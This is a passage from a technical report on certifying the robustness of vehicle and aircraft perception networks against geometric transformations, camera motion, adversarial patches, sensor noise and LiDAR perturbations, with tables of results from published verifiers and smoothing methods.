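With the same settings, Super-DeepG certified at least as many images as DeepG in every test. For rotations of up to 10° either way on CIFAR-10, each certified 65 of 100 images, 74 of which the network classified correctly without rotation. Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds per image, compared with 2,390 for DeepG. Some of that 315-fold speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU. Super-DeepG also certified 75 of the 79 correctly classified images for scaling and 69 of 72 for shear.

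Shorter ranges let the tool certify more images. For rotations of up to 30° on handwritten digits, it certified 86 of 100 images when it divided the range into 6° pieces. With 1° pieces it certified 98, which was every image the network classified correctly. On TinyImageNet it certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using 0.02° pieces and a network with no special training for rotation.

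In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to use during training. It was 60 to 42,600 times as fast as earlier verifiers, and they also used it to verify a driving network. According to Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, it gains this speed by being less precise. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, it certified 63.2% of images on a network trained for it, but at most 23% on the PGD-trained network for which Super-DeepG certified 65%.

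### Camera motion

Rotating a picture is only a rough substitute for moving the camera, because a real movement changes the perspective. For a flat surface such as a road sign, the change has an exact formula. Durand and colleagues, from Joby Aviation and the company Safe Intelligence, use a matrix called a homography:

$$H=K\Big(R-\frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)K^{-1}.$$

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and shift, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the distance to it. H maps each pixel position in the first view to its position in the second.

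If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the distance drops out of the formula, so it also holds for scenes that aren't flat. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1° yaw (a turn to the side) moves a point at the image centre by 17.5 pixels and a point 960 pixels from the centre by about 34. Rotating, scaling or shearing the picture can't reproduce that uneven stretching. If the camera shifts, the effect depends on distance, so a sideways shift of 10 cm moves a sign 10 m away by 10 pixels and a sign 100 m away by one.

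Durand and colleagues bound each pixel's value much as DeepG does, but they use several line segments per bound. They then pass these bounds to a complete verifier. They tested 100 images per dataset on networks from the verification competition. The table shows the percentage of images certified.

| Camera motion | Range | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0–5° | 61 | 69 |
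| Pitch | 0–5° | 5 | 10 |
| Yaw | 0–5° | 25 | 7 |
| Forward shift | 0–1 m | 50 | 21 |
| Sideways shift | 0–1 m | 73 | 83 |
| Vertical shift | 0–1 m | 53 | 24 |

The certified share is highest for roll and the sideways shift, which in this setting reduce to a rotation and a shear. Developers often include both in training data. The share is much lower for pitch and yaw, which change perspective. Larger movements are also harder to certify. For yaw on the digits, the certified share falls from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. On traffic signs, the verifier certified nothing for any of the six motions. The traffic-sign networks are probably the mostly one-bit ones for which no tool proved any property in the 2026 competition.

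The most practical test used a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. The classifier had not been trained for robustness. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of test images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 cm in 1.4 milliseconds. The classifier may still be correct on the uncertified images, because the pixel bounds also contain images that no camera movement produces. In the benchmark tests, for example, the search tolerance alone can widen each bound by 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, which is enough to prevent a proof on a brittle network.

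Randomized smoothing can also certify camera motion if the program adds noise to the camera's angle or position instead of the pixels. The smoothing theorem then gives a radius in degrees or metres. With noise of 2° in yaw and at least 99% of the votes for "stop sign", the radius is 2.33 × 2°, or about 4.7°. This radius doesn't shrink as the image gets larger, because only one quantity is noisy. But the program has to generate every noisy view, and when a camera shifts through a scene with depth, near objects move further across the image and uncover what is behind them. Durand and colleagues note that existing smoothing methods for camera motion need a point cloud, a set of measured 3D points. Developers can record one at a test site, but a vehicle with only cameras won't have one for an unfamiliar road. The homography needs no point cloud, but for shifts it requires a nearly flat scene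 in which nothing hides anything else.

### Patches

A patch attack puts arbitrary content in a small region of the image, as a printed sticker might. The pixels in that region can change by their full range, so norm-based certificates don't help. Defences instead rely on the patch being confined to that one region.

Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing classifies many small pieces of the image separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose the pieces are vertical bands 4 pixels wide, one starting at each of the 32 columns of a CIFAR-10 image and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. Switching one band's vote from the correct class to a rival reduces the lead by 2, so the patch can reduce it by at most 16. A vote of 25 to 7 could fall only to 17 to 15, leaving the prediction unchanged. There are few enough bands to count every vote, so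 unlike in ordinary smoothing, the certificate has no chance of error. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports about 57.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 5 × 5 patches, with 83.8% clean accuracy.

The drawback is that the network has to recognise objects from fragments. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) uses transformers for this task. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the transformers raise certified accuracy and need less computation, without a large drop in clean accuracy.

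Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide parts of the image instead. They use a set of masks such that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image (2% of the pixels), 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough. The defence works as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If all the answers with two masks agree with the answer under the first, return it.
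3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every combination of one or two masks. If it does, a patch can't cause an error at any step. In step 1, the network is correct under the mask that covers the patch, so its predictions can't all agree on a wrong answer. In step 2, a wrong answer can only come from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. One of the second masks then covers the patch and yields the correct answer, so the predictions don't all agree. Step 3 is safe because a correct minority answer would have passed step 2.

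The table compares the two methods with an earlier one based on interval bounds, using the results that Xiang and colleagues report. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8 / 30.8 | Infeasible | – |
| Derandomized smoothing | 83.9 / 56.2 | 44.4 / 14.0 | 4.7 s |
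| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 98.7 / 89.1 | 83.9 / 62.1 | 0.67 s |

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy is less than one point below the 84.8% that the same transformer achieves without the defence. Few of the certificates in this report reduce accuracy so little. The main drawback is speed, since a camera running at 30 frames a second captures 20 frames while the defence processes one. Using fewer masks cuts the processing time to 0.08 seconds per frame, but certified accuracy drops to 44.3%.

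The guarantee applies only if the patch is no larger than the masks allow for. Certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch. On a sample of 500 images, it was lower for two patches that each cover 1% of the image (45.8%) than for one that covers 2% (63.2%). According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, another defence, PatchGuard, loses all its robustness if the patch is even slightly larger than expected.

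Checking the certificate also requires a clean image with a known label. Developers can measure the share of certified images on a test set, but a vehicle can't run this check on a frame it has just captured. A 64 × 64 mask hides 8% of the picture and could completely cover a distant pedestrian, in which case the condition on the clean image fails. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in one image, which is closer to a road scene.

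### The veriFIRE wildfire detector

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), from the Hebrew University and the defence company Elbit Systems, apply these ideas to an industrial system that detects new wildfires from the air with an infrared camera. One network picks out suspicious regions. A second, with 92,481 parameters, compares a 25 × 25 pixel crop of the current frame with the same area in an earlier frame and produces a confidence score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Refaeli and colleagues verified the second network using real background recordings with artificial fires added to the current frame.

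The first property was that a stronger fire should not lower the score. The test multiplies the fire's pattern by a factor between 1 and 2, which an extra linear layer represents exactly, as it does for blur strength. α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases in under five minutes each. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds (56%) and found counterexamples for the other 877, where some brighter version of the fire scores lower than the original. This weakness is surprising, but it doesn't necessarily mean a missed fire, because the lower score may still be above the alarm threshold.

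The second property concerns the camera's optics. A distant new fire is smaller than a pixel, and the lens spreads its energy over a patch of about 5 × 5 pixels. The spread differs slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The sensor's maker supplied a function that computes the patch from the fire's position within the pixel (x and y) and a blur parameter σ. Laboratory measurements had shown the function's error to be negligible compared with sensor noise. Refaeli and colleagues multiplied the computed patch by the fire's intensity I and required the score to stay at or above the threshold for every allowed combination of x, y, σ and I. The ranges of σ and I are confidential.

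Because verifiers can't handle some of the operations in the maker's function, Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network, with 18,521 parameters, to approximate it. They placed this network before the detector and verified the two together, allowing four hours on a GPU for each background.

| Result | Backgrounds | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27% | 8,014 s |
| Counterexample found | 212 | 11% | 44 s |
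| Timed out | 1,251 | 62% | 4 h limit |

The paper describes an experiment with 1,698 backgrounds, but its results add up to 2,011. Its average of 2,188 seconds per query counts timeouts as taking no time. Counting each timeout as four hours raises the average to about 3.1 hours and the total to roughly 259 days of processor time. Most cases were too hard to settle within four hours, even though the detector was fairly small and there were only four parameters, compared with thousands of pixels.

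Each of the 548 proofs shows that, on one recorded background, the detector's score stays above the threshold for every patch that the imitation network can produce within the allowed ranges. Extending this result to the maker's blur function depends on the network imitating that function accurately throughout those ranges. Refaeli and colleagues checked the network's error on sampled parameter values held out of training and found that it was below the sensor's noise floor, but the error could be larger between those samples. Even an error below the noise floor could act like an adversarial perturbation. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the imitation network in future work.

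The counterexamples are easier to confirm, because an engineer can put the same four values into the maker's original function, add the resulting patch to the background and see whether the detector still misses the fire. Elbit's engineers already use the counterexamples to find backgrounds that cause trouble, and they add similar ones to the training data. For now, this may be the more dependable benefit.

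### Errors in the model of the disturbance

For all the parameter-based certificates, the real image equals T(x, κ) + r, where r is whatever the model leaves out. The proofs cover r = 0 and any other r that fits within the slack in the bounds. For the blur kernels, r includes the difference between a short streak and a faint long one. For the homography, it includes the effect of anything that sticks out of the flat surface.

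Even a minor modelling choice can change the share of images certified. When a real camera turns, new scenery enters at the edge of the image, but a program simulating the turn has to fill that gap with made-up content. On CIFAR-10, for yaw of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they filled it with a mirror image of the existing content.

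If engineers know that no pixel of r exceeds some limit e, they can widen every pixel's bounds by e and rerun the proof to cover the real disturbance. Each widened pixel adds an independent unknown, which makes the problem harder. In the wildfire detector, allowing for errors in the patch's 25 pixels would raise the number of unknowns from 4 to 29, and most cases already time out with 4. The limit e also has to come from outside the proof. A verifier can help to bound the error of an imitation network, but only measurements on real cameras can show how closely the maker's blur function, or any other model of a physical disturbance, matches the images the vehicle will receive.

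## Certificates for object detection, segmentation, pose and LiDAR

Most of the certificates so far prove that a class label stays the same. A vehicle's detector returns a list of boxes, its segmentation network returns a label for every pixel, and its depth or pose network returns numbers. Almost any change to the image moves a box edge by a fraction of a pixel, so a certificate can't require these outputs to stay exactly the same and has to state how much they may change.

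### Tolerances instead of labels

For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A\cup B)} .$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box under every perturbation in the budget. This is fairly lenient, because a box that covers only the upper 62.5% of a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.625 and passes, but a system that infers distance from the height of the box would place the person 60% too far away.

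Besides overlap, a planner needs the detector to find the object and produce no false boxes. To find the object, the detector must keep the confidence of at least one box of the right class above a threshold. The YOLO benchmark described earlier tests little more than whether the detector finds the object. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its network outputs 845 candidate boxes per image, any one of which is enough to pass.

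For a distance, an angle or a position, the natural property to certify is that a perturbation δ changes the network's output by at most τ, written |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ τ. This does not bound the error relative to the true value, so a distance estimate that stays 20 metres off under every allowed perturbation satisfies it.

### Median smoothing

Randomized smoothing for classification counts votes across noisy copies of the input, which doesn't work for numerical outputs such as box coordinates. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) showed that averaging the outputs instead gives weak guarantees, because a few extreme outputs can move an average a long way. Suppose the left edge of a box can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 pixels and averages 500 over the noisy copies. With noise of σ = 0.25 and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.36, the guarantee is only that the average stays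 between 75 and 925, even if every noisy copy gave exactly 500.

Chiang and colleagues use the median instead. For any position, "is the edge to the left of this?" is a yes-or-no question, so the smoothing theorem limits how far a perturbation can change the share of noisy copies that answer yes. If h_p(x) is the p-th percentile of the outputs on noisy copies of x, then for every perturbation shorter than ε,

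$$h_{\underline p}(x)\le h_{50\%}(x+\delta)\le h_{\overline p}(x),\qquad \underline p=\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma),\quad \overline p=\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma).$$

In the example, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the noisy outputs are normally distributed around 500 with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, the median edge moves by at most 14.4 pixels.

Detection adds a matching problem, because a detector may list a car first on one noisy copy and third on the next, or find a different number of objects. Medians over mismatched lists are meaningless. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by class and image region, then sort each group by position. They also remove most of the noise before detection. The percentile bounds then give a range for each of a box's four coordinates. The lowest possible IoU occurs at a combination of the ranges' endpoints, so they check all 16 combinations.

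The test used the 5,000 images of the COCO test set, with ε = 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. The table shows average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of boxes that are correct. The certified version also counts the false boxes that a perturbation might add.

| Detector | Ordinary (%) | Smoothed, no attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66 | 31.93 | 4.21 |
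| Mask R-CNN | 51.28 | 30.53 | 1.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47 | 29.89 | 1.54 |

Smoothing reduces YOLOv3's precision by a third, and the guaranteed precision is less than a tenth of the original. The perturbation budget is also tiny, changing each value in a 640 × 480 colour image by about a tenth of one level out of 255 if spread evenly. The certificates are probably loose, since an attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. That attack used 20 steps and only five noisy samples to estimate each gradient, so a stronger one might cause the detector to miss more objects.

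### Using the variance and slope of a regression network

The average can give useful guarantees if more is known about the network. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, measure two more quantities on the noisy copies, the variance C of the outputs and the length ‖G‖ of the smoothed network's gradient. They then work out the worst function consistent with both. For a perturbation of length R, the average can shift by at most

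$$\sqrt{C-\sigma^2\|G\|^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}+R\,\|G\| .$$

The certified radius is the largest R for which this stays within the tolerance τ. If only the variance is used, the radius is σ√ln(1 + τ²/C).

Suppose a network estimates an angle, the tolerance is 10°, σ is 0.5, and the outputs on noisy copies have a standard deviation of 5°. The variance alone gives a radius of 0.63. If the gradient is 10° per unit of distance, a steady slope accounts for all of the variation, so the first term of the bound is zero and the radius rises to 1.0.

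Zhang and Frank tested a tighter version, which also uses the mean and the known range of outputs, on a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. Over 100 images, the mean certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing, an earlier method that discards extreme outputs before averaging. With the tighter version, the estimate was within 10° of the truth and certified for 95% of the images at a radius of 0.15, and for 5% at 0.25. α-smoothing achieved 39% at 0.15. On a task of estimating age from photographs, with a tolerance of six years, the mean radius was 2.15 for the tighter version and 0.82 for α-smoothing.

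The statistical guarantee is weaker than in classification. These comparisons used 90% confidence, whereas classification papers usually use 99.9%, and the confidence intervals are exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity. In a separate test at 95% confidence, an attack pushed the output beyond the tolerance for 2 of 100 images while staying inside the certified radius, in one case with a perturbation 39% the size of that radius. This failure rate is within the permitted 5%, but the attack may have missed other false certificates.

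### Segmentation

Randomized smoothing for a segmentation network can use ordinary vote counting at every pixel. Each pass labels the whole frame, so all the pixels share the same noisy copies. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same idea to maps of the pixels that influence a classifier's decision.

A 1920 × 1080 frame has about two million pixels, so a 0.1% chance of error at each one allows about 2,000 false certificates per frame. The simplest correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of pixels, which leaves about a one-in-two-billion chance of error for each. This correction is valid even though neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together.

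The correction adds only modest computation. Suppose a pixel is certified only if its top label has a probability of at least 75%, which gives every certified pixel the same radius of 0.67σ. The correction raises the number of unanimous votes needed to establish that probability from 25 to 75.

Pixels that don't reach the threshold get no label. These abstentions are likely to concentrate along the outlines of objects, where the predicted boundary shifts between noisy copies. If the network abstains in a band two pixels wide just inside the outline of a pedestrian who fills 10 × 25 pixels, only 126 of the 250 pixels remain certified. The same band removes a much smaller share of a nearby truck's pixels. A high certified share averaged over the frame can therefore come mostly from road, sky and large vehicles.

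Counting certified pixels one at a time also underestimates the robustness of the whole segmentation map. Each uncertified pixel may have some perturbation that changes it, but an attacker has to choose one perturbation for the entire frame, and it probably can't change them all.

### LiDAR point clouds

A LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and returns a point cloud, an unordered list of 3D positions. An attacker or a fault can add, remove or move points.

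Voting over separate parts of the input, which resists patches on images, also works against added and removed points. A fixed rule assigns each point to one of, say, 100 groups by its coordinates. An added or removed point affects one group, and a moved point affects at most two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Each affected group can reduce the lead by 2, as with patches, so a vote of 70 to 30 for "car" survives any 19 added or removed points, or any 9 moved ones. But each group contains only about 1% of the points, so a distant pedestrian who returns 30 points would be missing from most of the groups.

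For attacks that move every point slightly, adding Gaussian noise to the coordinates gives an ordinary smoothing radius, measured in metres. With a noise standard deviation of 10 cm and 99% of the votes for the top class, the radius is 23 cm. This radius bounds the L2 norm of all the movements taken together, so if 10,000 points move equally, each can move by up to 2.3 mm.

Even a small rotation exceeds that distance, since turning a scan by 1° moves a point 50 metres away by 87 cm. As with images, the remedy is to certify a range of angles instead of a distance for each point. The geometry is simpler than for images because the angle determines the rotated coordinates exactly, with no interpolation between pixels. Rotating the scan models a sensor mounted slightly askew, but not another car turning, because a turning car exposes new surfaces to the laser and hides others.

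### Cameras and LiDAR together

*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) is the first certification framework for systems that fuse camera and LiDAR data. Using a driving simulator, it certifies robustness to two changes to the car ahead: a rotation of up to 30° either way, and a shift from 10 metres away to as far as 15 metres.

The method extends median smoothing. The simulator renders the scene at closely spaced angles, and the program adds separate noise to the image and the point cloud. Smoothing then has to cover only the gap between neighbouring angles. If M_x and M_p are the largest distances from any image and any point cloud in the range to the nearest rendered one, the guarantee uses the percentile

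$$\Phi\Big(-\sqrt{M_x^2/\sigma_x^2+M_p^2/\sigma_p^2}\,\Big)$$

of the noisy outputs, in place of the median. For M_x = 0.2, M_p = 0.15 and noise of 0.25 on both inputs, that is the 16th percentile. Covering 60° in steps of 0.1° with 1,000 noisy copies at each step takes 600,000 network passes per scene, so this is a check before deployment. It also assumes that within one tiny step the scene never differs more from the rendered one than it does at the end of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption empirically but did not prove it.

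Each pair in the table gives two percentages of 62 simulated scenes. The first is the share in which the detector's confidence is certified to stay at 0.8 or above, and the second is the share in which the IoU of the 3D boxes is certified to stay at 0.5 or above. Every model scored 100% on both when the scenes were unchanged.

| Model | Sensors | Rotation to 20° | Rotation to 30° | Shift, 10–11 m | Shift, 10–15 m |
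|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 65 / 42 | 27 / 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50 / 69 | 50 / 53 | 68 / 79 | 61 / 48 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100 / 0 | see below | 100 / 0 | 85 / 0 |

The table only partly supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones. In every column, a fusion model has the best certified detection, and CLOCs is the only model with useful guarantees of both kinds for all four changes. But for rotations of up to 20°, the LiDAR-only model certifies the box in every scene, while CLOCs does so in 69%. FocalsConv also does worse than the camera-only model on shifts. How a system combines camera and LiDAR data seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses both.

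A zero in the table often reflects a loose bound. Once smoothed, MVX-Net kept an IoU of at least 0.5 in all 62 scenes under every attack, but none of those scenes could be certified. SECOND's zeros for detection have a different cause. Its smoothed confidence actually fell below 0.8 in every scene, even where its box was accurate. The paper reports a certified detection rate of 99.71% for MVX-Net at 30°, which can't be right because an attack reduced the rate to 93.55% and no number of scenes out of 62 gives 99.71%.

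The tests were also small-scale. All the scenes came from one simulated town, with one car ahead and camera images of 64 × 87 pixels.

### Propagating bounds to a runway box

Bound propagation can certify bounding boxes without sampling, but only for small detectors. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on sonar detectors, describes verification of full-size models such as YOLOX as infeasible in most cases. Aircraft landing is a more promising application because the detector only has to find the runway, a large, flat object with standard markings. A small network may be enough for this, and engineers can state the required accuracy in metres and degrees.

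*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from the Airbus and ONERA group that later built Super-DeepG, uses a tool such as CROWN to bound each coordinate of the predicted box, then computes the lowest IoU within those bounds. Suppose the true runway box is 10 × 10 pixels and each edge of the predicted box may be off by one pixel. Interval arithmetic divides the smallest possible intersection, 64, by an upper bound on the union, 180, to get an IoU of 0.36, but no single box has both values. The IoU rises as any edge moves towards its true position, so the real minimum again lies at one of the 16 combinations of end points. Here the minimum is 0.64, for the 8 × 8 box, which is above the 0.5 threshold, while the interval result is below it.

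On 40 synthetic images of an approach to Reykjavík, with every pixel free to change by 0.0004, this step raised the share of certified boxes from 25% with interval arithmetic to 97% with the exact minimum. At 0.0008, it raised the share from zero to 28%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the larger budget is only a fifth of one 8-bit level. Uniform brightness changes were easier to certify against, with 67% of boxes certified at 0.008, or two levels. The guarantees were weaker when the aircraft was further from the runway.

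The network had three convolutional layers and output the four coordinates of a single box, which avoids two complications of ordinary detectors. One is box decoding. YOLO detectors compute a box's width as a preset width times the exponential of an output, so if that output can vary by 0.5 either way, the width can vary from 0.61 to 1.65 times its central value. The other is the step that keeps the box with the highest confidence score among several that overlap. A perturbation can change which box that is, so a proof has to cover every box that could have the highest score.

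### Aircraft pose

A landing system also needs the aircraft's pose, its position and orientation relative to the runway. In one published design, a first network draws a box around the runway, and a second finds the runway's corners in a crop around that box. Cohen and colleagues compared their first-stage results with an earlier verification of a second-stage network. All the first-stage test cases were certified at a perturbation budget of 0.0002, but all the second-stage cases were certified only at 0.00000001. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller budget as the limit for the whole system and call this combination naive. That limit may even be too high, because a perturbation that moves the box also changes the crop that the second network receives.

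Verifying each keypoint (a landmark such as a corner) separately rules out many errors that the system could tolerate. Suppose a system infers distance from the gap between two keypoints and can tolerate an error of 2 pixels in that gap. Separate checks have to limit each keypoint's error to 1 pixel, which excludes a harmless shift of both by 3 pixels in the same direction. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, check all the keypoints together. They compute the range of outputs the network can produce, then use a solver to search that range for any combination of keypoint errors outside the joint tolerance. If none exists, the image is certified.

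The network has 657,000 parameters and locates 23 keypoints on a parked airplane. Each proof covers every blend between a photograph and up to four copies with a person or vehicle pasted in. The table shows the results with one pasted object that doesn't overlap the airplane. "Passed testing" means 100 random blends stayed within the tolerance. The separate checks come from *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024).

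| Tolerance in rotation and position | Images within tolerance before any change | Passed testing | Certified jointly | Certified separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 200 of 200 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 198 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 190 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 97 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

At the loosest tolerance, nearly as many images are certified as pass testing. At the tightest, Luo and Liu certified 10 of the original 200 images. With four objects in front of the airplane, the certified share at the loosest tolerance fell to 51.6%, although every image passed testing. The blends also leave out most of what a real person might do, such as standing a step to the left of the pasted figure. The proofs cover keypoint errors, which Luo and Liu link to pose errors through a linear approximation.

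Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, replace the learned detector with a method that uses the known shape of a target, such as a runway number, and an event camera, which reliably registers edges. Before the flight, a program divides the possible poses into thousands of small sets and computes which pixels the target could light up from each. When an image arrives, the program discards every set that couldn't have produced the lit pixels, then uses the target's corners to trim the rest. The remaining sets are guaranteed to contain the true pose. None of the network certificates above can guarantee anything about the correct answer for a newly captured frame.

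The computed set of poses contained the true pose for all 100 simulated landing poses tested with each target, and for all 138 real images of a road-vehicle sign. The calculation took two to three and a half seconds per image. For the runway number, this set filled on average 0.16% of the volume of possible poses. Because a pose has six dimensions, each range would still be about a third of its original width if all six were reduced equally. Results were tighter close to the runway, where precision matters most. The guarantee requires that noise never erases the target's edges and, in the test with real images, that it alters at most 1% of the pixels. Fog or an object in front of the sign could violate the first condition.

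*LARD 2.0* (2026), which provides images for runway detection, concludes from earlier studies that landing by vision alone is technically feasible, but notes that most of those studies used proprietary data or a single simulator. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) also relies on a geometric model of the camera, which lets a verifier start from the aircraft's position instead of a recorded image. The proof can therefore cover a range of positions along the approach.

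## Whether robustness carries over to sensor noise

Every frame a vehicle records contains sensor noise, and ordinary noise levels fall outside the norm balls that most certificates cover. A robust network can still handle noise better than a standard one, because random changes cause fewer errors when the nearest input that the network gets wrong is further away. Experiments with digitally added noise mostly support this, but they also show that robust training makes networks worse in fog and at low contrast.

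### Noise in cameras and LiDAR

Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, so a pixel that collects N photons on average has a standard deviation of √N. That is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 20% at 25 photons. Read noise equivalent to 3 photons raises the 20% to 23%, because the variances add (√(25 + 9) ≈ 5.8). *Rawgment* (2022), a paper on training with simulated raw images, approximates this noise as Gaussian with a variance that depends on the signal, and describes the approximation as a good fit to real sensors. The approximation seems to be worse in very low light. According to *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the signal-independent noise is then too complicated for physics-based models and varies dramatically between sensors.

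Most robustness tests add independent Gaussian noise to the finished image, with the same standard deviation throughout. In *Noise2NoiseFlow* (2022), this noise model matched real camera noise clearly less well than a learned model did.

The image processor changes the noise further. A typical gamma curve (raising each value to the power 1/2.2) multiplies small changes by about 5.6 at 1% of full brightness and by 0.66 at 50%, so it amplifies noise in the shadows. Demosaicing spreads errors between neighbouring pixels. Denoising removes fine grain but can leave smooth blotches, and compression adds its own patterns.

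JPEG compression alone can undo most of the benefit of training on Gaussian noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an ImageNet classifier on images with Gaussian noise. On test images with Gaussian noise, it had 67.5% accuracy, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary network. On the published version of the same benchmark, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files, it had 40.3% and the ordinary network had 36.6%. Compression reduced the lead from 27 points to 4, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

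An error of 0.1 nanoseconds in timing a LiDAR pulse moves a point by 1.5 cm along the beam. The returning light also weakens with distance, and a dark or wet surface may reflect too little light for the sensor to detect. Missing points are therefore spread unevenly over the scan, and a distant pedestrian in dark clothes can lose a much larger share of points than the nearby road.

### The geometry of noise

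A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 levels out of 255, the ℓ2 length of the noise is close to 0.02 × √150,528 ≈ 7.8. The largest change to any one value is typically about 23 levels, and 43% of the values change by more than 4 levels, the usual ImageNet budget. The noisy image therefore exceeds that budget, and it also lies outside the certified sets in the ImageNet smoothing results above, where the largest ℓ2 radius was 3.

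A certificate for the clean image therefore doesn't limit the error rate under this noise. A network could be provably correct everywhere within a radius of 0.5 of that image and still be wrong on almost every noisy copy.

Real networks rarely behave that badly, because noise spreads its length over all directions. Along any single direction chosen in advance, it moves the image by only about 0.02. If the decision boundary is a plane at distance r, only movement towards that plane matters, and the error rate is

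$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{0.02}\right).$$

The error probability is 16% at r = 0.02, 0.6% at r = 0.05, and about one in 3.5 million at r = 0.1. A camera running at 30 frames a second would take 32 hours to record 3.5 million frames. Small increases in the distance to the boundary can therefore remove nearly all errors under mild noise, even when r is far smaller than 7.8.

Correlated noise weakens this protection. If the image processor makes the noise identical in all three colours across each 2 × 2 block of pixels, twelve values move together, and the standard deviation along that shared direction is 0.02 × √12 ≈ 0.069. If the boundary at r = 0.1 lies in that direction, the error rate is 7% instead of one in 3.5 million, even though each pixel is as noisy as before. Tests with independent noise can therefore greatly underestimate a real camera's error rate.

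For a smoothed classifier, mild sensor noise adds little to the noise the method already uses. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.25 and sensor noise of standard deviation 0.02, the combined standard deviation is √(0.25² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.251. If "car" still receives 99% of the votes on average over the sensor noise, then another class can win a majority in at most 2% of noisy frames. The true share is probably much lower, but the certified radius does not show this.

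The same geometry applies to LiDAR. If each of 10,000 points has a range error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the L2 norm of the errors is about 2 metres, nearly nine times the 23 cm radius in the earlier example. The vote in the example with 100 groups of points was safe against 19 missing points, but losing 1% of the scan removes 100. If the losses are random, each group loses only about one of its 100 points and the vote should hardly change, but an object may disappear from the scan if all the lost points belong to it.

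### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues used the plane formula in reverse, to calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image at standard deviation σ, and its boundary is a plane, the nearest error lies at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same half-space distance as in the smoothing proof. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of that strength has a length of about 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. On this account, ordinary errors in noise and the large number of pixels are enough to explain adversarial examples, without a peculiar decision boundary.

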